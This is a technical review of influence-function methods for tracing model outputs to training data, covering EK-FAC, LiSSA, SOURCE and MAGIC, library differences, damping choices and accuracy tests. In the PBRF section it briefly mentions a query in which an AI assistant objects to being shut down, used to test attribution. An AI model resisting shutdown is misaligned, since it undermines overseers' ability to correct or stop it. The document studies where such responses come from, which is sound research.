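The output has one row per query and one column per training example, or 600 million scores for the MNIST test set. The README's example sets `train=True` for both datasets, so it would use the training images as queries and produce 3.6 billion scores. Scoring a few training examples against themselves is still useful for checking the sign convention. If the measurement is the training loss, an example's score for itself is gᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g, up to sign. That expression can't be negative, so a negative score means that the library includes the minus sign.

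For a language model, computing gradients for the training corpus takes most of the compute. Bergson's developers estimate that EK-FAC needs as much compute as one or two training runs. Users can fit the factors on a sample, but the scoring pass has to cover every candidate document. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) leaves out the eigenvalue correction to save the second fitting pass and the eigenvector storage. This is reasonable there because the method only uses the scores to distinguish two sets of prompts.

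### Bergson, simple-influence and other libraries

The research organisation EleutherAI develops Bergson and added EK-FAC to it between January and April 2026, according to the *Bergson* README. Bergson's `hessian` command offers a wider choice of curvature matrices, which its *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* page lists with their options. One is gradient autocorrelation, the average product of a layer's gradient with itself, which is in effect an empirical Fisher block and is practical only after heavy compression. The others are K-FAC, with or without eigenvalue correction; TK-FAC, a variant that keeps the trace of each block correct; and the matrix from the Shampoo optimizer. A separate command, `bergson ekfac`, runs everything from fitting to scores.

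Bergson can also measure behaviour that has no natural loss function. The user generates several responses to a prompt, has a language model grade how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and supplies the grades as rewards. Bergson then uses the gradient of a reinforcement-learning loss as the query.

Quirke and colleagues looked for the largest model each library could handle on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. With EK-FAC, both Bergson and Kronfluence reached 14 billion parameters. With a plain gradient dot product, Bergson reached 72 billion and Kronfluence 32 billion. Memory probably explains most of the difference between the two methods, since uncompressed EK-FAC factors need several times as much memory as the model. The dattri library reached 0.77 billion parameters with EK-FAC, and only after it was patched to accept language-model inputs.

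Simple-influence is a small reference implementation for people who want to read and adapt the code. It shares a GitHub account with Kronfluence, which pomonam recommends for production use. Simple-influence runs on a single GPU, but it covers more kinds of layer than Kronfluence, using a full matrix for normalisation layers and a diagonal one for embeddings. It also implements SOURCE, Bae and colleagues' 2024 method, which follows training through several checkpoints.

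| | Kronfluence | Bergson | simple-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker-factored options | K-FAC, EK-FAC | K-FAC, EK-FAC, TK-FAC, Shampoo | EK-FAC |
| Layers covered | linear, 2D convolution | linear, 1D to 3D convolution | linear, 2D convolution, normalisation, embedding |
| Multiple GPUs | yes | yes | no |
| Largest language model | 14 billion parameters (tested limit) | 14 billion parameters (tested limit) | GPT-2 (supplied example) |

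Another option, curvlinops, is a general PyTorch library for curvature matrices. It provides the EK-FAC matrix and its damped inverse, but users must compute the gradients and dot products themselves. The quanda library includes a wrapper for Kronfluence.

### Damping

A value of λ that works in one program can be far too large in another, because some programs use λ as an absolute number and others scale it to each layer. If one layer has a mean eigenvalue of 0.01 and another has a mean of 0.000001, an absolute λ of 0.001 is a tenth of the first layer's mean but a thousand times the second's. The second layer's term is then close to a plain dot product and roughly a thousand times smaller than it would be with light damping. Grosse and colleagues set λ to 0.1 times each layer's mean eigenvalue, which keeps the damping the same relative to that mean in both layers.

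Published settings for the damping term λ differ. *Concept Influence* (2026), which traces behaviours such as "evil" responses to fine-tuning data, uses curvlinops with λ = 0.001 for every layer. Bergson scales λ to the mean eigenvalue, as jammastergirish (2026) explains in the open pull request *Add first-class K-FAC support to build*. An early version of that request included a setting with a default of 0.1, but a later revision removed the setting.

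One can also derive λ from how the model was trained. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) sets λ to the weight decay, because an L2 penalty on the weights adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian. SOURCE with a single training segment reduces to EK-FAC with λ = 1/(ηK), where η is the average learning rate and K is the number of updates. With η = 0.001 and 10,000 updates, λ is 0.1. This matches the extra damping from stopping LiSSA early, and the reason is the same. K steps of gradient descent barely move the parameters along directions with curvature well below 1/(ηK). This reasoning applies less directly to Adam, which gives every parameter its own step size.

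If the damping term λ is too small, the directions with the least curvature dominate the scores. With λ = 10⁻⁸, the inverse multiplies a gradient by 100 million along any direction where the measured curvature is zero, even if the zero only reflects a lack of data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* avoids this by using a pseudo-inverse, which removes every direction whose eigenvalue falls below a threshold.

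There is limited evidence on how much the exact damping value matters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 on two-layer networks. The correlation with retraining hardly changed for two of the four scoring methods and was less stable for the other two, with the clearest drop at large λ on MNIST. This twentyfold range is narrow, however, because the values in use differ by a factor of millions. Bergson's developers report in its *Limitations* that some toy models are sensitive to damping, but that they see no obvious sensitivity at the scale of GPT-2 and above.

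### Labels and fitting data

The curvlinops library can compute S by averaging exactly over all possible labels, sampling labels from the model, or using the training labels. It can also replace S with the identity matrix, which gives Benzing's FOOF. By default, it samples one label per data point. Exact averaging is feasible for ten digit classes but not for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Simple-influence leaves the sampling to the loss function that the user writes. If that function returns the ordinary training loss, the program still runs but fits EK-FAC to the empirical Fisher. When a model fits its training data very well, the eigenvalues can then be much smaller than λ, which moves the scores towards a plain dot product. The error may be modest for other models. In the diffusion experiments of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, using training targets lowered EK-FAC's LDS only slightly.

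*Concept Influence* fits the factors to 5,000 examples by default, each up to 1,536 tokens long. If each sequence's gradient, summed over its tokens, is roughly Gaussian along a given direction, the eigenvalue estimated for that direction has a typical error of about 2%. Each token counts as a separate sample for A and S, so these may be estimated from millions of samples.

Small samples cause more trouble when each example passes through a layer only once. If one fits the MNIST network's factors on 500 images, the S matrix of each hidden layer has 1,024 rows but a rank of at most 500, so at least 524 of its eigenvalues are zero. Measuring Λ on the same 500 images also gives zeros along the corresponding eigenvectors, and the damped inverse then multiplies any gradient in those directions by 1/λ. Measuring Λ on different images would give these directions a realistic curvature, but it wouldn't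 improve the eigenvectors.

### Numerical precision

Low precision can damage the curvature estimate without an error message. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256. A sum of squared pseudo-gradients stored in bf16 could therefore stop growing after a few hundred examples, and dividing it by the full number of examples would make the eigenvalues far too small. The other common 16-bit format, fp16, rounds a λ of 0.00000001 to zero. Since version 1.0.1, Kronfluence has computed the reciprocals of the eigenvalues at higher precision.

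Some models give inconsistent gradients for the same document depending on what else is in the batch. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* attributes this to fast attention routines. The command `bergson test_model_configuration` tries progressively stricter settings and reports which ones the model needs.

Higher precision can slow gradient collection. The Bergson developers timed the collection of gradients from 500 documents on one A100. OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, took 45.5 seconds in bf16 and 131.8 seconds in full 32-bit precision. An intermediate setting, which stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies matrices in the less precise TF32 format, took 51.3 seconds. On the smaller Pythia-160M, this setting was faster than bf16. These timings don't measure attribution accuracy, and Quirke and colleagues note that the effect of gradient precision on accuracy is still poorly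 understood.

### Which layers the program tracks

A library can compute scores even if it has skipped most of the model. In the Hugging Face version of GPT-2, the attention and MLP weights are in `Conv1D` modules, which do the same job as `nn.Linear`. A library that handles only `nn.Linear` would include the output layer and little else. Simple-influence's GPT-2 example therefore converts the `Conv1D` modules to `nn.Linear` first, whereas Bergson handles them directly.

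Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs called experts, have a similar problem. Recent versions store all the experts' weights in one fused parameter, and Quirke and colleagues found that neither Bergson nor Kronfluence tracks it. The experts usually hold most of the model's weights, so the scores would cover only a small part of the network. Comparing the number of tracked parameters with the model's total reveals the problem.

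Bergson's module filter can also mislead, because it excludes the layers that match the pattern. Someone who enters the pattern for MLP layers to reproduce the setup of Grosse and colleagues would get scores from everything except the MLPs. Bergson leaves out bias gradients by default, and as of May 2026 its K-FAC code failed if the user turned them on, because A lacked the extra row and column for the constant input. A maintainer said he did not expect biases to matter much.

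### Gradient normalisation

Some users scale each gradient to unit length before taking dot products, which turns the score into a cosine similarity. This stops long or high-loss documents from dominating the ranking merely because their gradients are large. But gradient size is part of what an influence function estimates, so the normalised scores no longer predict how much the output would change. The first-order argument for adding scores to predict the effect of removing a group of examples no longer applies either.

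The order of preconditioning and normalisation also matters. Without normalisation, a user can apply the inverse curvature to the query alone. With normalisation, Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing* prescribes multiplying both gradients by the inverse square root of the curvature before scaling them to unit length. Suppose the damped curvature is 100 along one direction and 1 along two others, the query gradient is (0, 1, 0), and two training examples have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Their ordinary influence scores are equal. The prescribed procedure gives them cosines of 0.71 and 0.32. Applying the full inverse to the query and then scaling the raw training gradients to unit length gives 0.10 and 0.32, which reverses the ranking. The first example ranks lower because its raw gradient is large along the high-curvature direction, where it would hardly move the parameters.

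Scaling gradients to unit length also magnifies the rounding error in gradients that are almost zero, such as those of tokens the model predicts with near certainty. Bergson offers label smoothing, which keeps these gradients away from zero by shifting a little of the target probability to other tokens. It is off by default, and turning it on changes the loss used to compute the scores.

Another kind of normalisation divides each component of the gradient by its typical size during training, which the Adam optimizer has already recorded. Applying this to both the query and the training gradients acts as a diagonal curvature correction based on the training labels. Combining it with EK-FAC factors fitted to unnormalised gradients would correct for curvature twice.

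Comparisons between complete methods don't show whether normalisation helps. TrackStar, a method for attribution in pretraining, scales compressed gradients to unit length and uses Adam's statistics and an empirical Fisher matrix. When Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well each method found the relevant training data, K-FAC did best on all four linguistic phenomena and TrackStar did best on facts. The two methods also use different curvature matrices, so normalisation may not be the reason for either result.

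## Accuracy against exact curvature and iterative solvers

EK-FAC is an approximation, so it can give poor scores even when the program tracks the right layers and uses the right labels and damping. In a very small network, one can compute the exact matrices and measure how much accuracy each simplification loses. Larger models need another reference, usually the PBRF or an iterative solver such as LiSSA.

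### Exact matrices in small networks

Hong and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with exact curvature. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, using 1,617 images of 8 by 8 pixels for training and 179 as queries. They chose tanh units so that R, the part of the Hessian that G leaves out, would include curvature within layers as well as between them. A network with eight hidden layers of 16 units has only about 3,000 parameters, so its full Hessian, with about 10 million entries, fits easily in memory.

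The comparison covered five matrices, each simplifying the one before it: the Hessian, G, the exact layer blocks of G, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Computing the LDS required training 5,000 models for every combination of depth, width and training length, with 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the training set.

The Hessians of these networks are singular or nearly so, which makes the exact inverse an unreliable reference. Hong and colleagues therefore multiplied a vector v by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, which should return something close to v if the approximation is good. Writing Ĥ for the approximate matrix, the error is

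error = average of ‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖²

where v runs over the gradients of the training examples.

Matrices with a lower error generally had a higher LDS. The Hessian had the highest, followed closely by G and then, in order, by the exact blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The influence formula assumes a unique optimum, which these networks don't have, so computing it more exactly might not have predicted retraining any better.

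The table shows how much each of the four steps contributes to the gap between the Hessian and K-FAC, for networks with eight layers of 16 units. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and all numbers are percentages of the total increase in error or the total loss of LDS.

| Training and measure | Hessian to G | G to layer blocks | Layer blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
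| 10 epochs, error | 4 | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 epochs, LDS loss | 72 | 13 | −2 | 18 |
| 100 epochs, error | 3 | 13 | 27 | 58 |
| 100 epochs, LDS loss | 19 | 26 | 30 | 24 |
| 1,000 epochs, error | under 1 | 8 | 51 | 41 |
| 1,000 epochs, LDS loss | 5 | 47 | 9 | 39 |

(Hong and colleagues describe one of the LDS figures as percentage points, but the four steps add up to 100 in every setting, so they must be shares of the total loss.)

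K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the error at 10 and 100 epochs. At 1,000 epochs, they account for 41% of the error, while the step from exact blocks to EK-FAC accounts for 51%. That step introduces the Kronecker eigenbasis, and correcting the eigenvalues cannot remove the error this causes. By then, the eigenbasis had moved closer to the true one and the errors of all the methods had shrunk, so the step's larger share is of a smaller total error.

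A step's share of the error poorly predicts its share of the LDS loss. At 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G causes 3.5% of the error but 72% of the LDS loss. At 1,000 epochs, dropping the cross-layer entries causes 8% of the error and 47% of the LDS loss. The −2 in the table means EK-FAC predicted retraining slightly better than the exact blocks did, despite its larger error.

### Why the error and the LDS disagree

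The error measure is part of the explanation. Suppose an approximation has the right eigenvectors but estimates a curvature of h as ĥ. The component of v along that direction ends up multiplied by h/ĥ, so its contribution to the error is proportional to (h/ĥ − 1)². This factor is 81 when the estimate is ten times too small but only 0.81 when it is ten times too large, and it never exceeds 1 for any overestimate.

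In an influence score, however, halving the curvature in one direction doubles that direction's term, while overestimating the curvature a thousandfold makes the term a thousand times too small. Both mistakes add about 1 to the error. The error is therefore very sensitive to directions whose influence is overestimated, but it barely distinguishes a moderate underestimate from one that removes almost all of a direction's influence.

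Conversely, if an approximation halves every curvature, its error is 1, but all influence scores double and the LDS doesn't change. *Better Hessians Matter* does not remove such common scale factors before comparing methods. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* describes a way to do so. It applies the true Hessian to a set of training gradients, then the approximate inverse, and finds the single number α that brings the results closest to the original gradients. The objective is quadratic in α, so it can be solved directly, and no retraining is needed. Rescaling EK-FAC this way left the ordinary LDS unchanged, but the predicted changes in the distribution of outputs looked reasonable only after the rescaling.

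The large LDS loss at 10 epochs needs another explanation. Early in training, the model's outputs are still far from the labels, so R is large. The exact Hessian keeps R, and it predicted retraining better despite any negative curvature.

Omitting R by replacing the Hessian with G adds no error when the target is the PBRF, which also excludes R, but it can lower the LDS. Training usually stops well before a language model fits its data closely, so the early-training result may be more relevant to language models than the result at 1,000 epochs. But the early-training result comes from a single small architecture, and Hong and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are not negligible for deep networks or short training, both of which apply here.

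### Depth and width

With more layers, the error rose and the LDS fell for every method. To find out why, Hong and colleagues measured properties of the matrices. In deeper networks, R made up more of the Hessian, and the cross-layer entries made up much more of G. The Kronecker approximations also got worse. The eigenvalues of both K-FAC and EK-FAC were further from those of the exact blocks, and so were the leading eigenvectors, which the two methods share.

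Width had a smaller effect on these properties. The next table gives the remaining settings, all trained for 100 epochs. The depth comparison also includes the eight-layer network at 100 epochs from the previous table.

| Network and measure | Hessian to G | G to layer blocks | Layer blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 16 units, error | under 1 | 7 | 29 | 65 |
| 1 layer of 16 units, LDS loss | 12 | 9 | 34 | 46 |
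| 4 layers of 16 units, error | under 1 | 9 | 39 | 52 |
| 4 layers of 16 units, LDS loss | 40 | 25 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 layer of 32 units, error | 1 | 20 | 9 | 70 |
| 1 layer of 32 units, LDS loss | 12 | 47 | 10 | 31 |
| 1 layer of 64 units, error | 4 | 22 | 39 | 35 |
| 1 layer of 64 units, LDS loss | 19 | 25 | 21 | 35 |
| 1 layer of 128 units, error | 9 | 20 | 26 | 45 |
| 1 layer of 128 units, LDS loss | 14 | 43 | 10 | 32 |

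Dropping the cross-layer entries accounts for 9% of the LDS loss with one layer of 16 units, 25% with four layers and 26% with eight. This fits the growth of cross-layer curvature with depth. The effect of width is harder to reconcile, because widening a single layer from 16 to 32 units raises the share from 9% to 47%, a larger increase than any from depth, although width is supposed to matter less. These shares may be noisy, particularly where the total LDS loss is small.

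G's share of the error also grows with width, from 1% to 9%, although theory predicts that R becomes negligible in very wide networks. A layer of 128 units is probably far from that limit.

In the tables of *Better Hessians Matter*, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC causes more than half of the error in five of the eight distinct settings, but never more than 46% of the loss in attribution quality (LDS). This only partly supports the paper's abstract, which attributes most of the error and most of the LDS loss to K-FAC's eigenvalues. Correcting the eigenvalues still raised the LDS in all eight settings. The benefit is less certain for language models, since Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement in attribution from the correction on GPT-2-type models.

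EK-FAC removes the eigenvalue error, so the other three steps matter more to its users. At 1,000 epochs, dropping the cross-layer entries causes about three quarters of the LDS loss that remains with EK-FAC. With one layer of 32 or 128 units, it causes about two thirds. A more accurate approximation within each layer would not reduce this loss.

### The eigenvalue cutoff and other limits

Hong and colleagues removed every direction with a curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value and inverted the rest exactly, without damping. The gradient is therefore multiplied by about 9,000 along a direction with a curvature of 0.00011, but by zero along one with a curvature of 0.00009. A tiny error in an eigenvalue near the cutoff can add or remove a very large term.

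Hong and colleagues avoided damping because it would make the methods look more alike. That is sensible for isolating approximation errors, but attribution in practice uses damping, often quite a lot, so the differences between methods may then be smaller than in these experiments. They did not vary the cutoff or repeat the comparison with damping, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The networks also had no attention, convolutions or weights shared across positions. In a transformer, correlations between tokens add another source of error to the Kronecker factors, and tests on a digit classifier can't measure this error.

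*Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports a smaller comparison with exact curvature, in which dropping the cross-layer entries did less harm. On its smallest network, which has two hidden layers of 64 units and predicts the strength of concrete, the full Hessian and its diagonal blocks achieved about the same ordinary LDS. They differed only on a version of the score that uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the whole distribution of outputs, not just its average, moves when data are removed. However, the experiment used only 20 subsets, each with 10% of the data removed, so small differences in ordinary LDS would have been hard to detect.

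### Cross-layer curvature in language models

Theory gives some reason to hope that cross-layer entries matter less in language models. Hong and colleagues cite work showing that, in linear models and networks with one hidden layer, the off-diagonal blocks become small relative to the diagonal ones as the number of classes grows. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens instead of ten digits. But the result applies at random initialisation and doesn't cover deep or trained networks.

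Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured cross-layer curvature in trained language models without forming the Hessian. They moved the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along a vector v and compared the gradients at the two points:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

This requires two gradient computations. They computed Hv for a random v with all layers included, then set v to zero outside one transformer layer and computed the product again. The difference between the two results within that layer comes from the cross-layer entries of H.

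Keeping only the diagonal blocks gives a poor estimate of Hv. For Qwen-0.6B, which has 28 transformer layers, the difference between this estimate and the full product was on average 94% of the size of the full product. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.31.

A random v has components in all 28 layers, so 27 other layers contribute to the product in any given layer. If their contributions are independent, a cosine of 0.31 implies that together they have about nine times the squared size of the layer's own contribution, or about a third of it each. The total error can therefore be large even when each cross-layer block is smaller than the diagonal ones.

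For a fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter code model, the relative error was 1.21 and the cosine was 0.004. Granziol and Juarev interpret this as strong coupling between layers, but coupling alone would be unlikely to produce these values. A layer's own contribution is part of the full product, so the two should normally be positively correlated. Two unrelated vectors would produce an error above 1 and a cosine near zero. The average difference between the vectors was 0.0044, which is below the typical numerical error of about 0.01 that Granziol and Juarev report for their method in 16-bit arithmetic. If the measurement used that precision, rounding could explain much of the result. The Qwen measurement is stronger evidence because its average difference was 0.082.

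Neither measurement directly gives the error in an influence score. Both use the Hessian rather than G, and both multiply random vectors by the matrix, whereas attribution multiplies gradients by its inverse. In their small network, Martens and Grosse found that dropping cross-layer blocks caused much more error in the matrix than in its damped inverse. But EK-FAC also drops the entries between different weight matrices in the same transformer layer, which Granziol and Juarev kept. Granziol and Juarev's result makes it unsafe to assume that layers in language models are nearly independent, but only a test of the damped inverse would show how much this matters for attribution.

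### The PBRF test

Grosse and colleagues tested the scores themselves against the PBRF, which they chose partly to avoid retraining a large model for every example. Computing the PBRF involves minimising its objective for a training example and recording how much the query's loss changes.

The small-scale tests used two regression datasets (concrete strength and building energy use) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). The model was a 20-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a network with two hidden layers for each of the other datasets. For each dataset, Grosse and colleagues picked a random test example as the query and 500 random training examples to score. They optimised the PBRF objective to convergence and computed the Pearson correlation between the results and the scores. They repeated this with ten different queries and averaged the correlations.

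They also ran the test on their 810-million-parameter language model, using five queries, including the one about inflation and another in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. At this size they could not be confident of minimising the PBRF objective accurately, so they approximated the minimum with many steps of the Adam optimizer. Any error in that approximation would tend to lower the correlation even for a perfect influence estimate.

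On every task, including the language model, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated about equally well with the PBRF, and both correlated better than plain gradient dot products. Using the curvature matrix therefore improves the scores, and EK-FAC approximates it well enough to match LiSSA, the usual iterative method.

EK-FAC and gradient dot products also ranked different training sequences as most influential. For the shutdown query, EK-FAC's top result was a talk about the 300 Spartans that describes warriors who knew they would not return. The top result from dot products was a transcript of a craft tutorial with a prize draw. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC's top sequences clearly shared words with the queries, while those from dot products had no noticeable connection to them. Shared words don't prove influence, but a ranking unrelated to the query would be hard to use.

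EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA at computing influences for ten queries, even including the time to fit the EK-FAC factors. Grosse and colleagues set LiSSA's number of steps to the number of data points, so the solve for each query would process at least as many examples as a full pass over the data. EK-FAC reuses the factors from its two fitting passes for every query, so its speed advantage grows with the number of queries. Both methods must also compute the gradients of the training examples, so the advantage is smaller for a complete search of a corpus than for the IHVPs alone.

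### What a tie with LiSSA means

A practical LiSSA run may stop far short of the exact damped inverse. After J steps, the fraction of the answer still missing along a direction with curvature h is

(1 − α(h + λ))ᴶ⁺¹

With α = 0.01, λ = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the iterative solution is accurate to within 0.01% along a direction with a curvature of 1. Along a direction with zero curvature, it has reached only 1% of its final value and would need about 300,000 steps to reach 95%. Random minibatches also add noise. EK-FAC doesn't have this problem with flat directions, but it gets some of the directions wrong and omits the curvature terms that connect different layers.

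EK-FAC and LiSSA can thus reach similar accuracy while making different errors. If each correlates 0.9 with the PBRF, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.62. Comparing both with the PBRF is more informative than comparing them only with each other, because the PBRF is a separate reference. But a tie doesn't show how well an accurate solve would do. Wang and colleagues report that better-converged iterative solves outperform EK-FAC, most clearly on ResNet-9, a convolutional network, so the tie is probably partly due to LiSSA's own errors.

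The random choice of training examples also limits the test. In a separate analysis, Grosse and colleagues found that large influence scores are rare and roughly follow a power law. On their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A random sample of 500 sequences contains about five from the top 1%. But the top 500 results from a search of 10 million sequences are the top 0.005%, and a random sample of 500 will usually contain none of those. A high correlation on random examples is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that EK-FAC ranks the highest-scoring sequences correctly.

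Other iterative solvers may be no better as references. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of vision-language models to training samples, tried conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving large linear systems, on the raw Hessian. The largest influence values kept changing as iterations increased from 10 to 40 to 160. Conjugate gradients requires a matrix with only positive eigenvalues, and a neural network's Hessian can have negative ones. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, although they call that result only indicative because they don't know the model's training data.

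An accurate solution is of little use if the matrix contains little information about curvature. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* also tried replacing the Hessian with the empirical Fisher, which is better behaved, and the solver worked properly. But the resulting IHVP pointed in almost the same direction as the original gradient (alignment 0.987), so the scores were close to plain gradient similarity. The data provided curvature information in only a few directions, and damping determined the rest.

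Accurate solves are also slow for large models. Granziol and Juarev computed one Hessian-vector product for a 32-billion-parameter model in 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs, using a batch of 64 sequences. At that speed, a solve with 1,000 products takes 2.6 hours per query. This is feasible for checking EK-FAC on a few queries, but not for routine use.

### Finding mislabelled data

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* compares LiSSA and EK-FAC in theory, then uses influence functions to find mislabelled images. It derives a bound on LiSSA's error that shrinks with every step, at a rate set by the flattest direction. It then argues that EK-FAC has a much smaller error for large models because it needs no iteration. This does not follow, because LiSSA's truncation error disappears with enough steps, while EK-FAC has a structural error that running longer does not reduce. The EK-FAC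 bound also omits the error from the Kronecker eigenbasis.

The practical test uses self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss. A wrongly labelled example tends to have high self-influence because little in the rest of the data supports its label. The experiment changed 10% of the training labels at random, retrained the model and ranked the examples by self-influence so that a person could check the highest-ranked ones first. The models ranged from a simple convolutional network on MNIST to an image transformer on photographs of food. With the original MNIST labels, 16 of the top 20 images were judged mislabelled or ambiguous on visual inspection.

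Finding mislabelled examples by self-influence is useful, but it is a weak test of the curvature approximation. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to one class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has a norm of about 0.01 if the label is that class, and about 1.4 if the label is wrong. Self-influence grows with the square of the gradient, so the wrong label can raise it roughly ten-thousandfold even if curvature is ignored. A method that misjudged the curvature by a factor of ten would still find such examples, and so might a plain ranking by loss. Curvature matters more once the model has memorised the wrong labels, because their gradients are then small too.

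The same work reports LDS values of 0.50 on MNIST, 0.47 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.46 on a dataset of flowers and 0.43 on the food photographs. It doesn't specify whether LiSSA or EK-FAC produced these values, so we can't use them to determine which solver is more accurate.

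## Accuracy against retraining and known causes

The PBRF keeps a model close to its trained parameters, but people who remove data usually train a new model, so they need scores that predict the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues tested such predictions in 2024 on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, with models of 560,000 to 120 million parameters. They compared EK-FAC, fitted to the attention weights as well as the MLP weights, with their own method, SOURCE, which adds information about the course of training. When each method used a single training run, SOURCE reached a higher LDS than EK-FAC on every task.

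### Following an example through training

SOURCE approximates unrolled differentiation, which takes the derivative of the final parameters through every training step. Give example zₘ the weight 1 + ε whenever it appears in a batch of B examples. After T steps, the final parameters θ_T respond to ε as follows:

dθ_T/dε = −Σₖ (ηₖδₖ/B) J_{T−1} ⋯ Jₖ₊₁ gₖ, with Jₖ = I − ηₖHₖ

Here ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, δₖ is the number of times zₘ appears in that step's batch, gₖ is the gradient of zₘ's loss at that step, and Hₖ is the Hessian of the batch loss. Each appearance pushes the parameters along −gₖ, and every later step multiplies that push by another J. Along a direction with curvature h, this factor is 1 − ηh, so an example's effect fades faster along sharp directions than along flat ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred later steps shrink the push to 0.003% of its original size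 if h is 1, but only to 99% if h is 0.001.

If the gradient and curvature stay constant, the pushes from K steps add up to the gradient times

(1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ) / h

With enough steps this approaches 1/h, the factor in the influence formula. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a more general version of this limit that doesn't require a convex loss. Unrolling and the influence formula differ along directions where training hasn't converged. With 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, unrolling multiplies a gradient by 10 along a direction with zero curvature. EK-FAC with λ = 10⁻⁸, the value Bae and colleagues used, multiplies it by 100 million.

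Exact unrolling has to store or recompute every training step, and the largest model for which Bae and colleagues knew of an exact calculation had 300,000 parameters. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It estimates the curvature with EK-FAC, which gives explicit eigenvalues and so simplifies the remaining calculation. For a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, SOURCE multiplies the component of an example's gradient along each eigenvector by (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ, where σ is the eigenvalue. It then multiplies the result by e^(−ηKσ) for each later segment, using that segment's values of η, K and σ.

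Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints grouped into three segments. This takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC, since every checkpoint needs its own factors and training gradients. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment first, which reduces this to three times as much.

### What following training adds

The table gives LDS values on Fashion-MNIST for scores from one model and for scores averaged over ten models with different seeds, except that TRAK has its own way of combining models. TracIn adds up gradient dot products over the checkpoints. HYDRA unrolls training but sets the curvature to zero. Downsampling trains 512 models on random halves of the data and compares those trained on an example with those that weren't, without using gradients.

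| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Downsampling | – | 0.11 (512 models) |

SOURCE does as well with one training run as EK-FAC does with ten. The gap between SOURCE and HYDRA suggests that curvature matters a great deal even when a method follows the course of training. Downsampling did poorly even though it measures retraining directly, probably because 512 noisy outcomes are too few to estimate the effects of about 6,000 training examples. With ten models, SOURCE also had the highest LDS on every other task except CIFAR-10.

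Some of SOURCE's advantage may be due to damping, since SOURCE with one segment is roughly EK-FAC with damping λ = 1/(ηK). For the Fashion-MNIST network, which trained for about 1,900 steps at an effective learning rate of 0.3, that λ is about 0.002. The EK-FAC baseline used a λ more than 100,000 times smaller, so it gave far more weight to directions with almost no measured curvature. Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE could be effective with one segment and that more segments usually helped. Running EK-FAC with λ = 0.002 would show how much of the gain requires checkpoints.

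EK-FAC did particularly badly when training stopped early. Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST and of the targets in a regression dataset, and trained for only three epochs. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining best, and EK-FAC did worse than TracIn, which ignores curvature, although EK-FAC had beaten TracIn on the fully trained networks. The Fashion-MNIST training ran for about 280 steps at an effective learning rate of 0.1, which implies a λ of roughly 0.035, so the very small λ was an even worse match here.

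Bae and colleagues also trained models in two stages to study how data from the first stage affected the final model. For example, one network first learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then digits rotated by 30. EK-FAC cannot represent the order of the stages, so they pooled the data from both when applying it. SOURCE accounts for forgetting in the second stage through the factor e^(−ηKσ). In these two-stage and early-stopping tests, SOURCE with one training run usually beat the other methods with ten.

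The LDS sums scores over half the training set, so it is a weak test of the highest-ranked examples. For each of 100 correctly classified test examples per task, Bae and colleagues therefore also removed the training examples that each method ranked highest and retrained. Removing the examples SOURCE ranked highest changed more predictions than removing those EK-FAC ranked highest, including on CIFAR-10.

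SOURCE needs checkpoints, learning rates and step counts, which outsiders rarely have for a released model. Bae and colleagues also warn that gradients and curvature may change so drastically during the pretraining of large transformers that a few segments are not enough.

### MAGIC and its cost

Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced MAGIC in 2025, which unrolls training without SOURCE's approximations. Bergson's developers report LDS values of about 0.3 for fast attribution methods and above 0.9 for MAGIC in favourable settings. The influence formula's first-order approximation can therefore be very accurate, at least in those settings, and most of the error in fast methods must have other causes.

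MAGIC requires a backward pass through the whole training run. Each pass scores all training examples, but only for one query or one fixed combination of queries, so a hundred separate queries need a hundred passes. EK-FAC reuses the same factors for every query. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC and SOURCE out of their tests because these methods scale poorly to many queries.

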